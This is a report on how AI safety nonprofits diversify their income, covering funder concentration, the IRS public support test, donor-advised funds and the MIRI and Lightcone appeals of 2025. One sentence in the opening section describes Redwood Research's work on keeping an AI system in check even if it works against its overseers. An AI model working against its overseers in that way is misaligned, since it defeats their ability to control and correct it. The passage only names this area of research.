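# How AI safety nonprofits diversify their income, and what it costs them

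## Who pays for AI safety work, and what counts as diversification

AI safety nonprofits are research groups, training programs and policy organizations that try to reduce the chance of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them rely on donations, which come mostly from a few very rich people. The largest source by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Many of the nonprofits would like to depend on it less through revenue diversification, which means drawing income from several sources so that losing one does not close the organization.

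### What the nonprofits do, and why few can sell it

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort the work that Coefficient supports into three groups. "Visibility" means finding out what AI systems can do, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, belongs to this group. "Safeguards" are technical and legal protections against the worst outcomes. They include the work of Redwood Research, which designs ways to keep an AI system in check even if it works against its overseers. "Capacity" is the supply of trained people and working institutions, and this group includes BlueDot Impact, which runs courses.

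Little AI safety work has a natural customer. Epoch's data helps journalists and officials whether or not they pay, so few have a reason to pay. Economists call such things public goods, which markets tend to undersupply. AI developers have the most use for safety research, but a group that depends on their fees is in a poor position to criticize them. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that organizations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He is hardly a neutral witness, since Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Still, it is hard to think of a buyer who would have paid for Redwood's research and let everyone else read it.

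Some AI safety nonprofits sell courses, venue hire or evaluations of AI models. The money they receive for these goods and services is earned income. A donation is money given without a return, and a grant is a donation from an institution, usually for a stated purpose or period. A payer may call almost anything a grant, but the US tax agency, the IRS, looks at who benefits. Under the IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008), money from a government or foundation is not a contribution if it pays for a service, facility or product that mainly benefits the payer. Under the companion *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts III) Instructions* (2008), fees for services and sales of goods are program service revenue. American charities still report the two kinds of income separately, according to JRCPA's *Tax Brief* (2026).

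Donations also differ in how freely a charity can spend them. PwC's *Donor-imposed restrictions* explains that restricted money comes with a limit on its use, which the donor either states or makes clear through the circumstances of the gift. In PwC's example, a nonprofit receives $10,000 for an exhibition that costs $12,000. It can spend the gift only on the exhibition and must find the other $2,000 elsewhere. A group with ten restricted grants for ten projects may look well diversified but have no money for general expenses such as accounting.

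### The funders

The most current public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, 2026. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects, describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that mainly directs Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409M | $1B |
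| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process for the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and since 2026 of Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
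| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant process for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | | $17M | $53M |
| Total | | about $566M | about $1.85B |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Longview was the second-largest funder in 2025, with about 11%, and SFF supplied 6%.

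The 2025 percentage is probably a little high. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Using the $351 million figure instead lowers the 2025 share to 69%.

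In the September post, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work alone, and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far. This mostly resolves the concern that 54% is too high. The concern arose because Manifund took its $1 billion figure for 2026 from a statement about catastrophic risks of every kind, and Coefficient Giving likewise tells job applicants to expect around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity together.

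The remaining problems pull in different directions:

- Some money appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself; AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The effect is small. Striking BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 column moves Coefficient's share by less than a point.
- Coefficient's public database omits some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Private grants by other funders are harder still to count.
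- The forecasts are soft. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, and without its $250 million Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down.
- Even past giving is uncertain. Longview put its 2025 total at over $50 million in an appeal titled *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, while Manifund cites later statements of over $60 million and, for all causes, over $75 million.

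Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures, over $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz always meant Coefficient's research and recommendations for other donors too. Good Ventures' share of AI safety money is therefore smaller than Coefficient's, though Moskovitz also gave outside Coefficient in 2026. A grantee may not notice much difference, since the same staff judge its application regardless of whose money would fund it.

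### Why grantees want other money

The most obvious reason to diversify is to survive the loss of a major funder. In 2024 Good Ventures dropped several lines of work that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and declined to enter others, such as research on whether digital minds could matter morally. It had reopened the digital minds area by October 2025, but a group without other income might not have survived until then. Coefficient's own leadership called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

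A second donor also lets a group do work that the first will not fund. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures sometimes passes over opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. It also acknowledges that Coefficient was too slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. Coefficient was glad that AISTOF had been funding some of this research in the meantime.

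Diversifying can also help a group's credibility, because a politician may discount advice from a group whose donors he distrusts. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-center groups do better with recognizably right-of-center funders, and that groups working on European policy do better with European ones. American charities also have a legal reason to diversify, because a charity with too few donors can lose the favorable status of a public charity.

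Some grantees cap the share of their budget they will take from any one source. Coefficient Giving points out that such a cap works like a matching grant, a pledge that pays out in proportion to what others give. If a group will accept at most a fraction *c* of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from anyone else lets it accept another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from Good Ventures. That is one dollar if the cap is one half, and 50 cents if it is one third. This is a good argument to put to a new donor. But a group that keeps strictly to a cap of one half must also give up a Good Ventures dollar for each outside dollar it loses.

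These motives suggest four questions to ask of any new source of income:

- How much money does it bring, relative to the budget?
- How much staff time does it take to win and keep?
- Who gains influence over the organization's work?
- Would the money vanish at the same time as the main donor's?

The number of donors doesn't show how much a nonprofit depends on the largest one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). A copy of Coefficient's grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows one grant of $28.7 million over three years, dated September 2025. If the total was close to $30 million, about 95% of it came from Coefficient. The other funders may still give FAR.AI a second opinion on its work or increase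 their support later, but their share could not keep an organization of that size open.

### Is diversification possible at all?

Much of the debate about this has taken place on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A skeptical argument posted there in late 2024 drew a good deal of attention. It began with a tally of 2023 giving by funders close to the movement, across all causes but excluding the charity evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient, under its old name, had given $691 million, or 89% of the total. SFF had given $33 million, and everyone else together about $54 million.

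The average share of income that organizations get from Coefficient, weighted by budget, must equal Coefficient's share of all the money, which was 89%. A small group can rely on Coefficient much less than that because its budget hardly affects the average, but a large group can do so only if it finds donors from outside the pool. The skeptic roughly estimated that groups with budgets under $500,000 could diversify, that those between $500,000 and $5 million would struggle, and that above $5 million it was close to impossible. Ordinary donors could not close the gap either. Perhaps a thousand people in the movement took well-paid jobs in order to donate, and together they might give $25 million to $50 million a year.

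The identity is correct, but what it implies depends on the share of funding that comes from outside Coefficient. If every outside dollar went to groups that took exactly half their income from Coefficient, those groups could account for at most 22% of all spending on the 2023 figures. The same calculation using Manifund's table, which covers only AI safety, gives 55% for 2025 and 92% for 2026. If the forecasts hold, diversification has gone from nearly impossible to arithmetically possible for most of the field.

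Funding doesn't spread evenly, though, because other funders favor particular grantees and Coefficient is urging its strongest grantees to grow. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, or about $35 million a year. For that to be only half of Redwood's budget, Redwood would have to raise another $35 million a year from other funders, which is as much as SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025.

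Critics of the skeptical case replied that it left out governments and foundations with no tie to effective altruism. These funders pay for work the movement values, and many of its organizations had never asked them for money. Their money also usually takes less away from other projects the movement would want to fund. The skeptic granted much of this but doubted that it changed the total, since another funder the size of SFF would only have brought 89% down to 85%. Others warned that outside donors bring their own priorities, and that a charity can drift toward those priorities without quite deciding to. Several people pointed to the wealth of AI company employees as another possible source, though in 2024 this was mostly guesswork.

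Imma, who earns to give, agreed that a few dozen medium-sized donors would make an organization more secure than one or two very large ones, and had tried to be such a donor. This was difficult because Imma had no expertise in the field and a full-time job in another, which left only evenings and weekends for research. Many donors in that position will tend to rely on the same few advisers, which brings back some of the dependence that having many donors was meant to remove.

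The reply I find hardest to dismiss is about size.

Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, chose to stay at about $2 million a year. At that size, enough funders rated it highly that it could limit each to a quarter of its budget. At $8 million, it expected one or two funders to supply over 80%. On this view, a group should not grow as large as its most generous donor would fund, because that donor may be wrong about it, and having several independent funders is a check on that error. But a group that stays smaller leaves some work undone. Coefficient argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, and that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, so money now is worth more than money in two years. A group that believes this will find it hard to turn down a large grant just to keep its funding diversified.

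A later contribution to the debate compared Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. The comparison is not exact, because other AI safety funders exist, but it came with a useful test of whether any of them could become a grantee's majority funder if the main funder withdrew. For many grantees, none could. Their survival can then depend on one program officer's judgment, and they start to plan around what Coefficient will think. The comparison fits less well on price, since a textbook monopsonist uses its position to pay less, whereas Coefficient says it encourages grantees to consider larger budgets and higher salaries.

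Having more large funders would also create problems. They would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, and two of them might unknowingly fund the same project. They would face the unilateralist's curse: when any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic one, so each new funder raises the odds that someone funds it. Supporters of the monopsony comparison take this seriously, but they think it is an argument against having a hundred funders rather than against having five or ten that consult each other. They add that a lone funder can make a harmful grant too, and has no peer to dissuade it.

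## The IRS public support test

The legal reason to diversify is a calculation that most American charities must make every year. US tax law divides 501(c)(3) charities, which pay no income tax and can receive deductible gifts, into public charities and private foundations. Congress drew the line in 1969, after years of complaints that donors used foundations for private ends, and it gave foundations stricter rules. Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities regardless of who funds them, so a research center inside a university doesn't have to show that it has public support. An independent research or policy group usually has to show that enough of its money comes from the public. About 85% of public charities must meet this requirement, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test*.

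### The calculation

The usual version of the test is for charities that live mainly on donations. It comes from sections 509(a)(1) and 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code. The IRS regulation amounts to four steps:

1. Add up the charity's total support for the year in question and the four years before it. Gifts, grants and investment income go in. Fees for work that is part of the charity's mission, such as teaching a course, stay out of the calculation altogether.
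2. Count government grants in full as public support, along with grants from most other public charities.
3. Count gifts from anyone else, including private foundations, only up to 2% of total support per donor over the five years. Close relatives and the companies they largely own share one cap, so a married couple can't double it.
4. Divide public support by total support. At one third or more, the charity passes for that year and the next.

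Whatever a donor gives above the cap still counts toward total support. A very large grant therefore lowers the percentage until the grant is more than five years old.

A single donor can still supply far more than 2% of the budget. Leff (2026), in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right*, gives the example of a charity with $1 million of support, $686,000 of it from one donor. The charity passes because the other $314,000 comes from the public and the first $20,000 of the large gift counts too. Leff, a law professor, concludes that the test is not hard for charities that rely on donations. That is probably right for most of them, but the test is harder to pass for AI safety groups that get most of their money from Coefficient.

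For its first five years, a new charity only needs a reasonable expectation of passing the test, based on its plans and structure. In its sixth year it must pass on actual figures, but it may use either its latest five years or its first five.

### A worked example

If a charity has received $20 million over five years, the 2% cap is $400,000. The third column of the table shows the charity's public support if the private foundation gives its $14 million directly, and the last column shows it if the same money arrives through a donor-advised fund.

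| Source | Five-year total | Public support, paid directly | Public support, via a donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $14M | $0.4M | $14M |
| One individual | $3M | $0.4M | $0.4M |
| Small donors | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Government | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Public charity | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Total | $20M | $3.8M (19%) | $17.4M (87%) |

At 19%, the charity fails the one-third test. One more large donor would barely help, because no capped donor can add more than two percentage points. If ten unrelated donors had given the $17 million that came from the foundation and the individual, the charity would have reached 35%. It could also pass by raising about $4.1 million more from small donors over the five years (some $800,000 a year), which is four times what they now give in that period.

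### What happens at 19%

A charity with less than one third public support can still qualify if it has at least 10%, keeps trying to attract new money from the public, government or other public charities, and persuades the IRS that it is publicly supported in character. The IRS considers factors including how far the charity is above 10%, whether its support comes from many people or one family, and who sits on its board.

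Several of these factors suit AI safety groups. A charity has a stronger case if it regularly publishes research that universities or the public widely use, or if its board includes experts in the field. The IRS also makes allowance for causes that appeal to few people. The charity argues its case in writing on Schedule A, the part of its annual return that contains the calculation. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* uses a charity with 15% public support as its example, so one with 19% might still qualify. But a group with one funder that never asks anyone else for money would struggle to qualify this way.

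A charity's other option is to exclude an unusual grant from both public and total support. The grant must come from a disinterested donor attracted by the charity's public support, be unusual or unexpected in size, and be large enough to endanger the charity's status. Excluding the $14 million in the example would leave $6 million of total support and lower the cap to $120,000. Public support would then be $3.12 million, or 52%.

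EY's *Donation to community foundation may be treated as an unusual grant* (2025) describes a ruling in which the IRS allowed a community foundation to treat an expected gift as an unusual grant. The gift was many times larger than the total donations the foundation usually received in a year. The donor had given before, but never a substantial amount, and the foundation paid its running costs mainly from public support.

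Grants from an AI safety charity's main funder would rarely qualify as unusual grants. A gift is less likely to qualify if it comes from a founder or from someone who already supplied much of the budget, and relying on such gifts year after year to pay operating costs counts against the charity. A first large grant to an established group has a much better chance than a renewal. A charity that is unsure can use Form 8940 to ask the IRS for a ruling.

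Failing for one year does not change a charity's status. If a charity passes for 2024 and then fails both the one-third and the 10% tests for 2025 and 2026, it remains a public charity throughout 2025, because passing for 2024 covers the following year. From January 1, 2026, it owes the foundation tax on investment income and must file a foundation's annual return. From 2027 it is a private foundation for all purposes. After failing for 2025, the charity has 2026 to raise its share of public support, but the test covers five years, so one good year may not be enough.

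### The test for charities that sell things

A charity with a lot of earned income can qualify under section 509(a)(2) instead. The regulation for this test, *§ 1.509(a)-3 Broadly, publicly supported organizations*, requires more than one third of support to come from gifts, grants, membership fees and sales related to the charity's mission. No more than one third may come from investments and unrelated business. The test again covers a five-year period.

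This test sets tighter limits on large payers. Receipts from one customer count in any year only up to $5,000 or 1% of that year's support, whichever is greater. Gifts from substantial contributors, meaning the charity's largest donors, do not count at all. In the worked example, the foundation's $14 million and the individual's $3 million would no longer count as public support, which would fall to 15%. The charity would fail the test because it has no 10% alternative.

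Because of the cap on receipts, a few large contracts barely help a charity pass this test. If a charity had $4 million of support in a year, including a $1 million contract to evaluate models for one AI developer, only $40,000 of the contract would count as public support. If a hundred customers paid $10,000 each instead, the full $1 million would count. Switching to the first test doesn't always solve the problem, even though that test excludes mission-related fees. In an example from the IRS regulation, a research charity with a $500,000 government contract and $5,000 in small gifts cannot use the first test because almost all its money comes from the contract.

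Investment income makes both tests harder to pass, which matters to groups living on their savings, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies and warns about the risks of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports $595,907 in contributions and $894,015 in investment income for 2024. If all the investment income counts as support, public support for that year alone was at most about 40%, and less if any donor exceeded the cap. Investments made up the other 60%, well over the second test's limit of one third.

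These figures alone do not determine MIRI's status, because the calculation includes four other years. In 2023, contributions were twice as high, at $1.2 million. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, so more small donations would help its budget as well as its tax status.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. The charity, known as the sponsor, legally owns the money but almost always follows the donor's advice. Since the grant formally comes from a public charity, the recipient can normally count all of it as public support. This is how the charity in the example goes from 19% to 87% public support without any new donors.

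An AI safety group with a large grant from Coefficient may want to check who legally pays it, because a grant from a private foundation is subject to the cap. A grant from a donor-advised fund can count in full, even if the same people at Coefficient recommended both.

Donation platforms can have a similar effect. Every.org passes on its users' gifts as its own grants, and it tells charities in *Does each donation from Every.org count towards our public support test?* (2024) that they may treat each grant as public support. This matters only when a donor gives more than 2% of the charity's support, because smaller gifts would count in full anyway.

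Every.org's short answer leaves out an exception in the IRS regulation. The 2% cap applies again if a donor has "expressly or impliedly earmarked" the money for the recipient when giving it to the intermediary. This could cause problems for a platform whose users choose a charity before they pay, or for a donor who opens an advised account on the understanding that the whole balance will go straight to one group.

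Leff calls full counting a loophole and worries mainly about donors who control the recipient. A donor can put $1 million in an advised account, set up a new charity, and recommend that the sponsor grant it the money. The new charity then has 100% public support but only one real donor. Leff's real-world example is Leonard Leo, a conservative activist. Money from a trust that Leo controls went to an advised account at Schwab Charitable, and from there to the 85 Fund, a charity that Leo also controls. Such grants eventually made up almost all of the 85 Fund's revenue.

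Schwab Charitable, now called DAFgiving360, had a policy of generally refusing grants to organizations their donors control. Leff notes that the policy did not stop this grant, and doubts that the sponsor could afford to enforce a related rule about recipients' public support.

Supporting an independent research group through a donor-advised fund differs from what Leo did, but the public support calculation is the same. A high percentage on Schedule A is therefore weak evidence that a charity has many independent donors.

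In a 2017 notice, the Treasury and the IRS proposed to close the gap. Recipients would have to treat an advised grant as a gift from the donor who advised it, and all anonymous grants as gifts from one person. According to the National Law Review, a sponsor's grant would still count in full if the sponsor stated that no donor had advised it. A Senate bill in 2021 contained much the same rule. Either version would return the charity in the example to 19%.

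Neither has become law, and the proposal seems to have stalled. It was on the government's list of tax guidance priorities for 2024–2025 but not on the next one, and EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) said it was unclear whether work would continue. The latest list, dated September 29, 2026, includes guidance on "certain donor advised fund arrangements", which covers reporting requirements and taxes on improper payments from the funds. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026), which lists the projects most relevant to charities, mentions none on public support.

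In 2023 the Treasury proposed separate regulations on what counts as a donor-advised fund and which payments from it are taxable. They were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. For now, a charity can therefore plan on grants from these funds counting in full as public support. But a charity that passes the test only because of these grants should know what its percentage would be if they were capped, since several years of capped grants would be hard to offset quickly.

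### What losing the status costs

A charity that becomes a private foundation keeps its 501(c)(3) exemption, and its donors can still deduct their gifts, but only up to a lower limit. Philanthropy Roundtable gives the example of a donor with an income of $1 million who gives away $600,000. Under the rules for 2018 to 2025, the donor could deduct all of it if the recipient was a public charity, but only $300,000 if it was a typical grantmaking private foundation. The lower limit would not affect someone giving $100 a month, but it might matter to the wealthy AI company employees whom many groups hope to attract as donors.

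The charity itself would owe a 1.39% tax on net investment income and have to distribute at least 5% of its assets each year. Neither is a heavy burden for a working research group. MIRI would have owed about $12,400 in tax on its 2024 investment income. It also spent far more that year than 5% of its assets, which were about $16.5 million at year-end. Some groups that do their own research might qualify as operating foundations, a subtype with milder rules.

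The restrictions on what a foundation can do are more serious:

- It cannot lobby, which public charities may do within limits. For a group that works on AI legislation this could rule out part of its program.
- It faces stricter bans on transactions with board members and major donors.
- Other foundations must take more trouble to fund it. They have to investigate before the grant, sign a special agreement and collect reports afterwards, a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Some may prefer to fund someone else.

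A charity that has just lost its status for want of donors would thus find it harder to attract new ones.

### Is "tipping" a real danger?

Funders call it tipping when a private foundation's grant is so large that the recipient fails the test and becomes a private foundation too. Some funders limit their grants for fear of it. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, please get over the urban myth of “tipping”* argues that these limits do more harm than tipping itself. Several program officers told its author, a former nonprofit director, that they could give only so much because of the risk. Another nonprofit leader said a large foundation had moved its grants to big organizations for the same reason. The author invites funders to find one charity that lost its status because a foundation supplied 50%, 75% or 100% of its budget.

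Funders have the least reason to worry about the test. A foundation once had good reason to check a recipient's finances, because it could owe penalty taxes if its grant tipped the charity into private foundation status and it had not followed the procedures for funding another foundation. The Council on Foundations' *Providing Large Grants to Small Grantees* explains that a 1989 IRS procedure largely removed this risk. The foundation is safe if the recipient has a valid IRS letter confirming its status, the foundation knows of no imminent move to revoke the letter, and it does not control the recipient. But the Council also warns that a big grant can "wreak havoc" on a small recipient's public support calculation, which the 1989 procedure does not prevent.

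Amateur radio offers an example, though not a conclusive one. Open Research Institute, a nonprofit that develops open-source radio technology, received a large grant from Amateur Radio Digital Communications (ARDC). In *Your ARDC Grant, The IRS, and The Public Support Test*, Bruce Perens, a programmer and radio amateur, wrote that the test had surprised the institute. He suspected that the grant was too large for it ever to raise enough small donations to pass.

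Perens thought the IRS "might" reclassify the institute but reported no decision, so this is evidence of a concern rather than an actual loss. Perens also overstated the danger by treating the test as a single-year calculation and suggesting that failing it could end 501(c)(3) status and donors' deductions. The institute could have fallen back on the five-year average, the 10% route and possibly the unusual-grant exclusion.

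One large grant is unlikely to make a charity fail the test if it also raises money from the public. Years of dependence on one foundation can, and Nonprofit AF understates that risk. If a foundation supplies half of a charity's support and small donors supply the rest, public support is 52%. If the foundation supplies 75%, public support is 27%, and the charity must rely on the 10% route. If the foundation supplies all of it for five years, public support is 2%, and the charity fails.

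By the earlier estimate, Coefficient supplied about 95% of FAR.AI's commitments for 2025, so such shares are plausible in AI safety. If a private foundation supplied 95% of a group's support for five years, public support could not exceed 7%. FAR.AI may be safe, since its other years may look different and the legal payer may be a donor-advised fund, but a group in that position should do the calculation before it accepts the grant.

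A funder can structure its grant to help the recipient pass the test. The Council suggests paying in installments as the recipient meets fundraising targets. Perens planned to ask ARDC to give a new radio charity $2 for every $1 it raised from small donors. If the charity had no other income, small donors would provide one third of its support. ARDC's money would count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, bringing the public share to about 35%.

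## Two public appeals: MIRI and Lightcone

The most direct way for a charity to find new donors is to ask the public for money. Two AI safety nonprofits in Berkeley, California, did this at the end of 2025. MIRI wanted to add to its savings. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue called Lighthaven, was trying to stay open and had enough money to operate for less than a month.

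### MIRI's December drive

MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, because generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made one unnecessary. When it opened a new one in 2025, it wanted two years of spending in reserve (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so its target reserve was $16 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, so it needed to raise $6 million. SFF had promised $1.6 million if donors gave the same amount, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

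Donors gave MIRI $1,802,437, almost five times what a LessWrong user had predicted. Before Christmas, when the drive seemed to be failing, the user had projected from the pace of donations that MIRI would raise only $368,000 by the deadline and forfeit most of SFF's money. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), $1,287,584 of the total (71%) came on or after December 25, including $582,427 on December 31. That was the last day Americans could make a gift and deduct it from that year's taxes, and SFF's offer expired at the same time.

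This pattern makes planning harder. In early December MIRI could not say whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know how much money it would have.

With SFF's match, the drive raised $3,402,437, which was 57% of the target but still the largest total for a drive in MIRI's history. About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of that group's total, an average of about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. MIRI had not known how many past supporters to expect, since it mainly did technical research until about 2022 and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen, and people who made money from cryptocurrency had been important donors in earlier booms.

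In a summer drive in 2015, 263 donors gave MIRI $631,957. A second drive ten years later raised almost three times as much, but from only a third more people. By then, millions of people had seen interviews with MIRI's leaders, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller three months before the second drive. Most of the growth came from larger gifts, and inflation explains only part of the increase in gift size. It seems hard to turn a big audience into a big donor base.

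### The $12.9 million that followed

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the rest of the money, but in January an anonymous donor got in touch and offered the $2.9 million needed to reach its target. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors to the December drive | $1,802,437 | 11% |
| SFF match | $1,600,000 | 10% |
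| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| Total | $16,302,437 | 100% |

The small donors therefore gave 11% of the total, enough to run MIRI for less than three months. The new money and the $10 million MIRI already expected to have would together last more than three years at the planned rate of spending.

It is hard to say how much of the $12.9 million resulted from the appeal. The anonymous gift has the clearest connection, because the donor offered it to fill the gap the appeal had left. But this also means small donors may have added less than they thought. The gap was a little under $2.8 million on MIRI's first count, in January, and if small donors had given another $500,000, the anonymous donor might have given about $500,000 less. MIRI does not say why Moskovitz gave. The appeal may have shown him that MIRI had support, or his gift may have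 had nothing to do with the appeal.

The small gifts matter more for MIRI's tax status than for its budget. If the $16.3 million was all the support MIRI had, and the 2% cap in the public support test applied to the money from SFF, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor, each of the three could count for at most $326,000, and public support would be 17%. MIRI would fail the one-third test but could still try to qualify by the 10% route. Without the small donors' money, public support would be 6%, and MIRI would fail both. MIRI's actual five-year percentage may be much higher, especially if some of the money came through donor-advised funds.

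### Why Lightcone had to ask

Lightcone used to have institutional funders. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Good Ventures then stopped funding the area altogether. In late 2024 Lightcone appealed for about $3 million, blaming "a shifting funding landscape" in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

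By the next appeal, Lightcone had few possible funders. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a large source of donations, had collapsed in 2022. Government programs and AI companies funded research but not the infrastructure around it. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker within effective altruism, had helped in 2025, but Lightcone expected the fund's new leaders to worry more about their reputation.

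Lightcone Infrastructure told donors that many of its former funders still thought its work was cost-effective but had left because of political or institutional constraints. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Coefficient, supported part of this account. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and said that Good Ventures left before Coefficient had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone. But Rose did not know what Coefficient would have decided, and suspected that the benefit of extra funding diminished faster at Lightcone than at many other grantees. Lightcone's former funders may therefore have valued its past work without wanting to fund more of it.

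SFF could still fund Lightcone, but with two limitations. First, it does not let its recommenders, who decide how much each applicant should get, judge their friends' organizations. Lightcone's staff have many friends in this small field, so about half the recommenders usually had to stand aside. Second, Lightcone owed a debt to Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes. Tallinn had helped Lightcone pay a settlement to the FTX bankruptcy estate and treated part of that help as an advance, so he would pay only half of whatever SFF recommended until he had withheld $1.29 million.

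### What Lightcone asked for and what it got

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said publicly what would happen at each level of fundraising for 2026:

- Below $1.4 million, Lightcone would probably shut down. It would start selling Lighthaven and find somewhere to keep LessWrong's content.
- At $1.4 million it would survive, but would have to borrow against a neighboring property that it owned.
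- At $2 million it could carry on as before.
- At $3 million, the official goal, it could also try out new staff and start new projects.

The previous appeal had also aimed for $3 million and had raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors. Further donations during 2025, including grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, brought the year's total to about $3.1 million. Lightcone spent almost exactly that much on top of its earnings, which left it nearly out of cash at the end of the year. About $1 million of the spending went on an overdue interest payment for Lighthaven, whose rental income covered most of its other costs.

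The best available figures for the new appeal come from its page on the donation platform Every.org. Lightcone Infrastructure had received $1,404,191 there by March 2026. The total on its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) had reached $1,457,155 by June, and by August Lightcone had raised $1,458,355 of the page's $2 million goal.

Lightcone seems not to have published a closing total. Donations through the page alone exceeded the survival threshold by only about $58,000. SFF's match would add about $182,000, bringing the total to about $1.64 million. The actual total is probably higher, because some donors gave through other channels, such as a German charity or a direct transfer of shares. It is unclear whether it reached $2 million.

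Stating how much an organization needs to stay open gives donors useful information, because a gift that keeps it open is worth more than one that pays for a new feature. It can also confuse them. The first mark on the progress bar in Lightcone's appeal was $1 million, and at least two readers took this to be the amount Lightcone needed to survive. One urged Habryka to move the mark to $1.4 million. He had chosen round numbers because he thought donors would otherwise focus too much on bare survival, which would still mean large cuts.

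### Does a match bring in new money?

An SFF matching pledge works like a grant that depends on other donations. A charity can ask for a match when it applies, and SFF sets a rate and a maximum. SFF then pays at that rate for each dollar donors give, until donations reach the maximum. MIRI's rate was 1:1 on the first $1.6 million. Lightcone's was 12.5% on the first $2.6 million, so SFF would pay it at most $325,000.

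Lightcone had asked for 25%, but the debt to Tallinn halved this, with the other 12.5 cents per dollar going toward clearing the debt. If Lightcone had raised the full $2.6 million, it would have been close to receiving SFF's grants in full again. So each dollar was worth somewhat more to Lightcone than the advertised rate suggested, though the extra benefit would come only with later grants.

Whether a matched donation doubles a donor's impact, as charities often advertise, depends on what would have happened to the matching money otherwise. While MIRI's drive was open, a part-time SFF employee wrote on LessWrong that if donors did not give enough, the unused money would go back to Tallinn. The match did depend on donations in that sense, but the employee also guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant.

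If that guess is right, most of the $1.6 million would have reached MIRI anyway. By asking for a match, MIRI gained a somewhat larger offer and a good argument to put to donors, but risked losing money it could otherwise have counted on. SFF preferred this arrangement because a match lets it rely partly on other donors' judgment and rewards charities for finding other sources of income.

A match mainly redirects money. MIRI's donors released money that Tallinn could otherwise have kept or given to another charity. This is a good result for a donor who thinks MIRI is better than the alternatives, but it does not double the total going to AI safety. It is hard to estimate how much other charities lose, because SFF has no fixed budget and can give more in a round with strong applicants.

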